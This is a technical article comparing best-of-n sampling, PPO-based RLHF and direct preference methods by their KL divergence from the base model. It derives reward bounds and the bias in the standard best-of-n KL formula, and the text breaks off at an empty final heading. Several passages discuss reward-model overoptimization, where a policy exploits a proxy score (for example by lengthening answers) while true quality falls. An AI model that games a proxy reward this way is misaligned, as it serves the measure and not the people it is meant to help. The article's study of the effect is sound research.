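# KL divergence as a common measure of optimization strength across best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference training

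## Comparing optimization methods by their distance from the base model

Developers of chat assistants start from a language model that already writes fluent text and adjust it until people prefer its answers. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgements on pairs of responses, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements with a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Researchers who study what happens when this training goes too far usually plot response quality against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical distance between the adjusted model and the original, and treat this distance as the amount of optimization applied. That interpretation is natural when every point on the plot comes from a single method, but much less obviously right when the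 plot compares several methods.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The base policy is the model before optimization. In most experiments it has already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, which is why many papers call it the "SFT policy" or "reference policy". The proxy reward is the learned score that a method optimizes. The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth and that the method has no direct access to.

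Strong optimization against a reward model can make its scores diverge from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, varying how strongly they optimized the policies against an early version of their reward model. Human labelers then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

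Human labels cost too much for a fine-grained study of this curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model's labels instead. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized the proxy reward, the gold reward again rose and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak, where more optimization of the proxy reward lowers the gold reward.

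One cause is that a reward model knows little about responses unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy reward favours length without limit, and an optimized policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized one has improved at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't quite match the goal.

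### Three families of methods and their dials

Best-of-n sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system draws n responses from the base policy, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. This shifts the distribution of outputs toward high-scoring responses. At n = 1 the system is the base policy, and increasing n makes the selection stricter but requires more computation for each answer. Its KL divergence from the base policy can be calculated from n with a formula, without any measurement on the model.

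Policy-gradient fine-tuning uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to adjust the model's weights so that responses that score highly on the proxy reward become more probable. Each new batch of responses comes from the adjusted model, so the changes build on one another, and the model can end up writing text that the base model would almost never have produced. Developers can control how far the model moves through the number of training steps and the coefficient of a KL penalty, a term that subtracts some multiple of the KL from the reward. A larger coefficient holds the model closer to its starting point. Some developers barely use the penalty. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports a coefficient of 0.001 and adds that the term might be wholly unnecessary.

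Direct preference methods train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best-known of these methods, DPO, from the penalized objective just described, expected reward minus β times KL. The exact solution to that objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Solving the same equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of optimized to base probability, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the standard statistical model of human preferences, only differences in reward matter, so the constant cancels and the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model. Training on the DPO loss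 increases the preferred response's log ratio relative to the rejected one's. IPO and SLiC, two related methods, apply other loss functions to the same kind of data.

In direct preference training, β controls how far the policy moves from the base model, but papers disagree on whether a larger β means more or less movement. In the DPO derivation, a larger β keeps the solution closer to the base policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who work with IPO in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also describe a larger β as stronger regularization. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) instead treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data. The derivation supports the first interpretation, at least for a policy trained to the optimum. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), β is the KL coefficient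 divided by the noise in the annotators' choices, so β determines the strength of optimization only if the amount of label noise is also known.

An n of 16 in best-of-n sampling, two thousand steps of reinforcement learning and a β of 0.1 in direct preference training have no common unit. KL divergence from the base model is attractive because it seems to provide one.

### KL divergence over whole responses

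Take a response that the optimized policy wrote. Divide the probability that the optimized policy gives it by the probability that the base policy gives it. The quotient is the density ratio. KL is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio, first over responses drawn from the optimized policy and then over prompts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over prompts x and responses y drawn from π of ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

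Here π is the optimized policy and π₀ is the base policy. The logarithm is natural, so KL is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The probabilities are for whole responses. A response's KL is the sum of the contributions of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so KL per response can be hundreds of times KL per token.

A toy case shows what KL divergence measures. A user asks what year a bridge opened, and the model has only three possible responses. The proxy reward is 1 for the correct year and 0 for either of the two admissions of ignorance. The table compares the base policy with two altered ones.

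| | Proxy reward | Base policy | Tilted policy | Reworded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure." | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "I do not know." | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| The correct year | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Mean proxy reward | | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| KL from the base policy, in nats | | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Largest density ratio | | 1 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

For the tilted policy, the sum is 0.30 × ln 0.5 + 0.15 × ln 0.5 + 0.55 × ln 5.5 = −0.21 − 0.10 + 0.94 = 0.63 nats. This policy is an exponential tilt, so the two useless answers keep their original two-to-one ratio while the correct year becomes more likely relative to both. Best-of-8 would have a similar effect, returning the correct year 57 percent of the time. The reworded policy only replaces one way of admitting ignorance with another. Its KL divergence from the base policy equals the tilted policy's to two decimals,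 but it is no improvement on the base policy.

The order of the two policies in the formula matters. Averaging over the base policy's responses instead, and inverting the ratio, gives 0.45 nats for the tilted policy. A policy that always gave the correct year would have a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, in the usual direction and an infinite KL in the reverse direction, because it would never produce two responses that the base policy does produce. Overoptimization studies average over the optimized policy's responses, which are the ones users receive. The definition Tang and colleagues print inverts the ratio, which would make every value negative or zero. This is evidently a slip, because the estimation procedure they describe computes the KL in the usual direction.

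OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rule that helps show how large a nat is. If a system samples from the base policy until a response falls in a chosen set, its KL divergence from the base policy is the negative natural logarithm of the base policy's probability of that set. Accepting only the top 37 percent of responses therefore gives a KL of one nat, accepting the top 5 percent gives three nats, and accepting about one response in 22,000 gives ten.

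Most plots show d, the square root of KL, because near the base policy KL grows with the square of a change while the reward grows in proportion to it. In the toy case, moving one percentage point of probability from "I am not sure" to the correct year raises the mean proxy reward by 0.01 and adds 0.00057 nats of KL. Moving two points doubles the gain, to 0.02, but adds 0.0022 nats, nearly four times as much. A plot of reward against d therefore starts out as roughly a straight line. Anthropic's 2022 paper makes this argument for language models in general. The base policy has not been trained on the proxy reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak, where small changes would leave the reward flat. The paper reports roughly straight lines through much of RLHF training and infers that most of the training stays within the region where the approximation holds. Gao and colleagues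 plotted against d for the same reason. Taking the square root changes only the shape of a curve. Two policies with equal KL also have equal d, so using d cannot settle whether an equal distance means the same thing for two methods.

### Effort and drift

Two of the most directly relevant papers disagree on this point. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms, even if it orders the results of any one algorithm well. They argue that changes to a policy can increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little KL.

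Tang and colleagues use KL from the base policy as a budget when comparing optimization methods, citing Gao and colleagues for the set-up. They reason that algorithms differ in too many respects for a raw comparison to be fair, and that KL measures how far each policy has drifted, whatever the algorithm or its settings.

Some of this conflict comes from using KL to measure two different quantities. On the effort reading, KL measures how much optimization a method has applied to the reward. OpenAI's post uses this reading when it says that KL "measures how much optimization we have done", though it also warns, when discussing reinforcement learning, that "not all nats are equal". The 2022 study used KL mostly because earlier work had measured the optimization done by reinforcement learning that way, according to its first author, writing online as leogao.

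On the drift reading, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, for better or worse. The KL penalty is usually justified as a way to limit this drift. Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training, and Rafailov and colleagues give the same reason. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) calls this the main purpose of the penalty but doubts that the penalty always achieves it. Tang and colleagues use both readings in one sentence, saying that KL measures how far the policy drifts and "can be understood as an optimization budget consumed by the algorithm".

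KL measures drift by definition, since it depends only on the two distributions and not on the reward. Using it to measure effort requires the further assumption that all the methods put about the same share of their movement into things the proxy reward responds to. The tilted and reworded policies in the table violate this assumption completely, and real methods may violate it to some degree. Even as a measure of drift, KL is limited because it is an average. Both policies have a KL of 0.63 nats, yet the tilted one has made its most favoured response 5.5 times as probable as before and the reworded one only 2.7 times. If a reward model is least reliable on responses that used to be rare, policies with equal KL may not be equally exposed to its mistakes.

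The right comparison depends on what one wants to hold fixed. A matched-KL comparison evaluates methods at points where their KL from the base policy is equal, so that they have the same KL budget (the amount of KL a method may use, or turns out to have used). Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement, so a fair test must report both reward and KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots its new algorithm and PPO on axes of reward and KL. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training to hold every method to a target KL of 0.1 nats, in order "to fairly compare" them.

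A matched-proxy comparison instead compares methods at equal mean proxy reward. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another possible measure of the amount of optimization, since it is the quantity being optimized. This measure works well for best-of-n and PPO, which both maximize an explicit score. DPO and related methods train without one, so measuring them this way requires a reward model that was not used in their training.

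## The most reward a KL budget can buy

The most proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL can be calculated exactly, without an experiment, because the best policy for that KL has a simple form. KL therefore sets an upper limit on the gain in expected reward, but it does not measure the gain, since a policy with the same KL can gain half as much, gain nothing or lose reward.

### Why exponential tilting is optimal

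Exponential tilting, the starting point of the DPO derivation, is also the best way to spend a fixed budget. Write r(y) for the proxy reward of a response y to some prompt, and let b be a positive number. The tilted policy is

π_b(y) = π₀(y) · exp(b · r(y)) / Z_b

Here Z_b is the rescaling constant, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(b · r(y)) over all responses. The coefficient b is the inverse of β in the DPO derivation, so a larger b means a stronger tilt. The logarithm of the tilted policy's density ratio is b · r(y) − ln Z_b. Averaging this over the responses that some other policy π writes, and rearranging, gives

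b · (mean proxy reward of π) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln Z_b − KL(π ‖ π_b)

Suppose π may use at most K nats, and choose b so that the tilted policy uses exactly K. The first term on the right is then at most K, and the second is the same for every policy. The third is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when π is the tilted policy. Every other policy within the budget therefore earns less reward than the tilted policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result with standard convex optimization tools.

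The equation also shows that if a policy π uses the whole budget K, its mean reward is KL(π ‖ π_b)/b below the optimum. A policy that nearly matches the best possible reward at a given KL must therefore be close to the tilted policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. In the toy bridge example, b is 2.4 and the reworded policy's mean reward is 0.45 lower than the tilted policy's at almost the same KL. The KL of the reworded policy from the tilted one is therefore about 1.1 nats, which is more than the KL of either policy from the base policy.

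### The square-root ceiling

Suppose that the proxy scores of the base policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(b · r) and rescaling it produces another normal curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by b · s². That shift is the gain in mean reward. The KL between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s², which here comes to K = b²s²/2. Eliminating b leaves

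gain = s · √(2K)

One nat of KL can raise the proxy reward by at most 1.4 standard deviations, four nats by 2.8, and ten nats by 4.5. The maximum gain is 1.41 · s · d, which is a straight line on the usual plots. The earlier argument for a straight line applied only near the base policy, but when scores are normally distributed, the optimum follows the line at any distance.

The same ceiling applies to every other policy. For normal scores with mean m, ln Z_b equals b · m + b²s²/2. Substituting this into the equation above and dropping the last term, which can only reduce the reward, gives gain ≤ K/b + b · s²/2. This bound holds for any b and is smallest at b = √(2K)/s, where it equals s · √(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to all "sub-Gaussian" scores, those with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's,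 and concludes that the barrier "can not be broken with a better algorithm".

The largest gain a KL budget allows therefore depends on the shape of the score distribution under the base policy. With somewhat heavier tails (the "sub-gamma" case), Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to K, so large budgets could increase reward by more than the square root suggests. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all scores lie between 0 and some maximum R, the gain cannot exceed R · √(K/2). A bound that holds for a whole class of distributions can be loose for any one of them. In the toy case, for example, this bound is 0.56, but the true optimum gains 0.45. Reward models usually produce unbounded scores, so the normal case is the more common reference point.

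A KL figure in nats means little without s, the standard deviation of the base policy's scores. Four nats could raise reward by up to 2.8 units if s is 1, and by up to 8.5 if s is 3. A base policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves little to select from, so the possible gain is small at any KL.

### Best-of-n against the ceiling

The table compares the gain from best-of-n with the ceiling for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The gain is the expected maximum of n draws. The KL values come from the standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is exact when scores never tie. Real models can produce the same response twice, so for them the formula gives only an upper bound. The last two columns give win rates against the base policy.

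| n | KL in nats | Gain of best-of-n | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Best-of-n gets more than nine-tenths of the possible gain throughout. It misses the rest because its scores are distributed differently from those of a tilted policy. Tilting moves the whole bell curve up and keeps its width, while best-of-10 also narrows the curve, to a standard deviation of 0.59. A tilted policy could reach the same mean reward as best-of-10 with 1.18 nats of KL, whereas best-of-10 uses 1.40, about 18 percent more.

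#### Theory behind the near-optimality

Yang and colleagues set out to explain why, in experiments, best-of-n often beats reinforcement-learning methods designed to find the optimum. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If n grows exponentially with response length, so that log n keeps pace with the KL budget, the mean rewards of best-of-n and the tilted policy converge as responses become longer. In their numerical example, with three possible tokens, responses of ten tokens and n of about 3, best-of-n is already very close to the optimum.

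Real language models do not draw tokens independently. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) replace the independence assumption with a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and reach a similar conclusion. They prove that the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the length of the response, goes to zero as responses get longer. The total KL could still keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. They also still require the reward to be a sum of local terms, which poorly describes a reward model that judges the answer as a whole.

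Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the best-of-n and tilted policies coincide exactly for a single-token response with continuous scores. If a fraction F of the base policy's responses score below a given response with score r, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n · F^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(b · r). These factors agree everywhere only if F rises exponentially with the score up to a hard maximum. Scores distributed this way are densest at the very top, unlike a bell curve, so best-of-n will generally be close to optimal but not exactly optimal.

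Two variants of best-of-n are meant to close the remaining gap. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(b · r), so it approaches the tilted policy as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that selecting among blocks of m tokens takes exponentially more samples than selecting one token at a time, although token-by-token selection requires a reward score at every step. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses, where the Poisson mean is μ, and returns the best. By direct calculation, this multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u (from 0 to 1) of the base policy's scores by (1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Apart from the first factor, this is an exponential tilt by percentile.

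#### Win rate instead of mean reward

The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so many studies report a win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats another response drawn from the base policy. Comparing best-of-n with the base policy takes n + 1 responses, n for best-of-n and one for the base policy. If no scores tie, the highest-scoring response is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower this figure, so it is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

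A policy's win rate against the base policy is the average percentile of its responses among the base policy's scores. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL is therefore an exponential tilt of the base policy by percentile. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive its win rate and KL in closed form. They find that best-of-n's win rate is always less than one percentage point below this optimum, with the largest gap at n = 2. Beirami and colleagues find that, at equal KL, best-of-n wins more often than another form of rejection sampling, which redraws until a response reaches a threshold score.

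The next table lists policies that all have a KL of 1.40 nats from the base policy, again for normal scores with a standard deviation of 1.

| Policy | Gain in mean proxy reward | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt by score | +1.67 | 88% |
| Best-of-10 | +1.54 | 91% |
| Redraw until the response is in the top 25 percent | +1.28 | 88% |
| Rewording that leaves the scores unchanged | 0 | 50% |
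| Worst-of-10 | −1.54 | 9% |

All five policies have the same KL divergence. Which of the best two ranks higher depends on the measure of performance, since tilting by score has the higher mean reward while best-of-10 has the higher win rate. Calling a method "KL-optimal" is therefore incomplete without stating which measure it maximizes at a given KL.

### KL that buys no proxy reward

The rewording policy shows that a method can spend KL on changes the proxy reward ignores. The chain rule for KL, a textbook identity, separates this spending from the rest. Since a response determines its own score, its probability is the probability of that score multiplied by the probability of the response among all responses with that score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives

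KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL between the two distributions of proxy scores + average KL between π and π₀ among responses that share a score

The mean proxy reward depends only on how often each score occurs, so the second part of the KL divergence adds no proxy reward, whatever method produced the policy. This part is zero when the policy multiplies the probabilities of all equally scored responses by the same factor, as exponential tilting does by construction and best-of-n does when it breaks ties at random. The split follows from the chain rule, and Mroueh's proof of the KL bound for best-of-n relies on the same relationship between scores and responses.

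In the toy case, the tilted policy's 0.63 nats all come from the first part, the change in scores, while the reworded policy's 0.63 nats all come from the second, the change in wording. A policy could also change both. Suppose it gives the correct year 55 percent of the time, as the tilted policy does, but says "I do not know" in nine-tenths of the remaining cases. Its mean reward is still 0.55, but its KL is 0.94 nats, with 0.63 from scores and 0.32 from wording (the parts are rounded). On a plot of proxy reward against KL, it would look like a weaker optimizer than the tilted policy, although it gives the correct year equally often.

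Real reward models complicate the split, because they give nearly every response a slightly different score. Taken literally, almost no responses then share a score, and the second part vanishes for every policy. One remedy is to group responses whose scores differ by a negligible amount. Another is to use the equation for the tilted policy, which needs no groups. If π_b has the same mean proxy reward as π, then

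KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π_b ‖ π₀) + KL(π ‖ π_b)

The first term is the least KL needed to reach this much reward, and the second is the excess. For best-of-10, they are 1.18 and 0.22 nats. The excess for best-of-10 comes entirely from its narrower score distribution, while a trained model's excess may also come from changes in tone, length or formatting that hardly affect the score.

Excess KL is wasted only in the sense that it doesn't raise the proxy reward. A change that doesn't affect the proxy reward may still help or harm the user, and it may change the gold reward. Gui and colleagues warn that policies at one KL level could have "radically different qualitative behavior". In their experiments, response length varied widely between trained models in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

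The split makes precise the objection by Gao and colleagues that a policy can increase its KL without affecting the reward. If a trained policy has a lower proxy reward than the tilted optimum at the same KL, as policies trained by reinforcement learning often do, then some of its KL came from changes that did not raise the proxy reward. An equal-KL comparison of proxy reward can detect this, but not whether those changes were harmless.

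### Dividing the budget among prompts

Because KL is averaged over prompts, a method can divide the same KL budget among them in different ways. Some prompts allow many answers of very different quality, so the base policy's scores vary widely, while others have one obvious answer. A nat of KL raises proxy reward more on a prompt with widely spread scores, so giving every prompt the same KL generally doesn't maximize average proxy reward.

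Suppose two equally common prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Allowing K nats of KL on each prompt gives an average gain of (1 + 3)/2 · √(2K), or 2.83 · √K. Tilting both prompts with one shared coefficient b instead gives gains of b and 9b at KLs of b²/2 and 9b²/2. The average gain is then 5b and the average KL is 2.5b², so an average budget of K gives a gain of 3.16 · √K, about 12 percent more. In general, the shared coefficient replaces the mean of the standard deviations in the gain formula with their root mean square, so its advantage grows as the standard deviations become more unequal.

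The table applies this to an average of 1.40 nats, the KL of best-of-10.

| Method | KL on the prompt with s = 1 | KL on the prompt with s = 3 | Average gain | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting, one shared coefficient | 0.28 | 2.52 | 3.75 | 82% |
| Tilting, equal KL on each prompt | 1.40 | 1.40 | 3.35 | 88% |
| Best-of-10 on each prompt | 1.40 | 1.40 | 3.08 | 91% |

Best-of-n with a fixed n uses the same KL on every prompt, apart from the effect of repeated responses. It reaches 92 percent of the ceiling on each of the two prompts, but only 82 percent of what a shared coefficient could achieve with the same average KL. Best-of-n is therefore near-optimal for mean reward on each prompt separately, but not necessarily across prompts. Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt separately, while Mroueh limits the average and obtains a single multiplier for all prompts. Reinforcement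 learning with one KL coefficient also optimizes the average, so its ideal solution is the one in the first row.

The order reverses for win rate. Percentiles have the same distribution on every prompt, so spending the KL budget equally across prompts is optimal, even when scores are more widely spread on some prompts than on others. The extra reward in the first row is valuable only if score differences mean the same thing on different prompts. If a reward model uses a wider range of scores for creative writing than for arithmetic, a shared coefficient will change the creative answers most, even if users don't benefit most there.

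### How much KL the preference data can support

The argument for the ceiling on proxy reward also applies to gold reward. If the gold scores of the base policy's responses are normally distributed, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed √(2K) times their standard deviation. Whether a method can approach that limit depends on how well the proxy identifies good responses, which depends in turn on how much preference data the proxy was trained on.

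Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data to the bound. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. An annotator has compared M pairs of responses. They prove that any policy with a KL budget of K, however it uses the comparisons, satisfies

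gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K follows from the same argument as the ceiling for proxy reward. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The maximum of that many normal draws lies at most about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. The policy is therefore limited like a best-of-n sampler with n no greater than 2pM.

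Aouad and colleagues also construct a case close to the bound by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. For large budgets and data sets, its gain approaches σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Both results also cover annotators who make random errors. The practical advice is to grow the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theory is pessimistic in assuming that rewards are independent, which means a comparison gives no information about similar responses that nobody compared. Reward models are useful largely because they do generalize to such responses, and the fraction p only roughly represents that ability.

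Their experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues with larger and newer models. The gold reward model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters. The proxies started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the base policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts from a public chat data set and formed 300 pairs per prompt, which the gold model labelled. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding whole prompts as the data set grew, and evaluated them on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they increased n in best-of-n up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats by the standard formula, and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

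The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy and labels without errors, a fit of this form had an R² (the share of the variation in peak reward that it accounts for) of 0.992, against 0.803 for a fit in √M and 0.571 for a fit in M. For the 1.7 and 4 billion-parameter proxies, the √(ln M) fit had an R² of 0.989 and 0.972. Random labelling errors, which changed about a third of the labels, lowered R² for the two smaller proxies to 0.951 and 0.963, so the range of 97 to 99 percent in the paper's abstract applies only to error-free labels. Peak reward grew slowly with more data, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

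The data do not firmly establish the square root. For the smallest proxy, a fit in ln M without the root was statistically indistinguishable with clean labels, at 0.990, and marginally better with noisy ones. The square root fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The fits also test only the dependence on M, because Aouad and colleagues took the best point along each curve and did not fit a law for K. The √K half of the formula therefore rests on their proof and on earlier measurements by Gao and colleagues. The proof assumes normal gold scores, but in the four prompts the paper examines closely, gold scores have a longer tail on the low side.

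Replacing best-of-n with exponential tilting changed very little, with R² values of 0.991, 0.989 and 0.970 for the three proxies with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues describe tilting as an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They implemented it by reweighting the 8,192 base responses for each prompt according to their proxy scores, without changing any model's weights. The agreement is unsurprising because both procedures select only by proxy score and preserve the relative probabilities of equally scored responses. The paper leaves policy training to future work, so its results do not show whether a policy trained with PPO or DPO would obtain the same gold reward at the same KL divergence.

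## The KL of best-of-n sampling and the bias in its standard formula

The standard formula for the KL of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n, so researchers can plot best-of-n on a KL axis without computing any probabilities. When the base policy is likely to produce the same response twice, as with short factual answers, the formula overestimates the KL, sometimes by several nats.

### Deriving the formula

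Each response has a percentile v among the base policy's proxy scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If every response has its own score and a negligible probability, the percentiles of the base policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with density 1. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such draws. The largest is below v only if all n draws are below v, which happens with probability v^n. Differentiating gives the density n · v^(n−1). Since selection depends only on the percentile, this is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy. For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top, 1 at the 77th percentile and 0.02 at the median.

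KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln v) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln v averages −1/n when v is the largest of n uniform draws (the integral of n · v^(n−1) · ln v from 0 to 1).

The KL of best-of-n sampling is less than ln n, by nearly one nat when n is large. Sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution has a KL of ln n, and best-of-n resembles this but is less strict. About 35 percent of the time, none of ten draws falls in the top tenth, so best-of-10 returns something from below it.

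### How the formula came into use

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula without a derivation, in a footnote in the appendix of their 2020 paper. They used it to assign KLs of 1.2 nats to best-of-8, 3.2 to best-of-64 and 5.2 to best-of-512, while their PPO policies had KLs between 1.8 and 19 nats. They found that human labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies to be of similar quality at equal average reward, but the PPO policies had a higher KL from the baseline.

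OpenAI's 2022 post added the condition that the distribution must have no "point masses", meaning single outcomes with positive probability. Every language model violates this condition, because it builds responses from a finite vocabulary and so each response it can write has a positive probability. The formula can still be a good approximation if those probabilities are tiny. Later papers tended to use the formula without the condition. Gao and colleagues used it to compute all their best-of-n distances, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopted it as the definition of best-of-n's KL.

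The formula also measures distance only from the distribution that supplied the draws, which may not be the model named as the reference in a plot or table. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-n candidates at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so the formula gives the KL from this sharpened distribution. The KL from the unsharpened model adds the average log ratio of sharpened to unsharpened probability over the returned responses, and this term will usually be positive. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists best-of-64 at 3.17 nats in a column of distances from GPT-3, but the row's label suggests that the 64 candidates came from another model, FeedME. If so, the figure is the distance from FeedME.

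### Why repeated responses lower the KL

A response that the base policy often produces covers an interval of percentiles from a to b, whose width is the response's probability under that policy. Best-of-n returns the response with probability b^n − a^n, so its density ratio is (b^n − a^n)/(b − a), the average of n · v^(n−1) over the interval. The derivation above gives a higher ratio to the top of the interval than to the bottom, even though both are the same response. Replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the KL, because the function x · ln x is convex.

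From this inequality, Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound for every prompt and every n. Their proof requires each response to have a distinct score. Mroueh proves the same bound without that requirement by writing the scores as an increasing function of exponentially distributed random numbers. The distribution of the largest of n such numbers has a KL of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n from the distribution of a single one, and applying the same function to both can't increase the KL between them. Equality holds if scores are continuous and each response has its own score. More recently, Aminian and colleagues also treat the formula as an upper bound, and they derive one for soft best-of-n, ln[n/(1 + (n − 1) · exp(−b))], for scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. As b grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n and their bound rises to ln n, so it is looser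 than the formula by up to a nat.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that can write only two responses, a good one and a bad one, each with probability one-half. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2^(−n). At n = 10 this is about one in a thousand, so the policy nearly always gives the good response, whose probability has nearly doubled. The KL is therefore close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. Increasing n further barely changes the KL, because the bad response is already so rare, but the formula's value keeps rising.

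The table compares the formula with the exact KL for this model, for the toy bridge question (with ties broken at random), and for a model with 1,000 equally likely responses that all have different scores.

| n | Formula | Two equally likely responses | Toy bridge question | 1,000 equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
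| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 5.87 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

In each exact column, the KL levels off at the negative logarithm of the best response's probability under the base policy, which is ln 2, ln 10 and ln 1,000 in the three cases.

### When the error is small and when it has no limit

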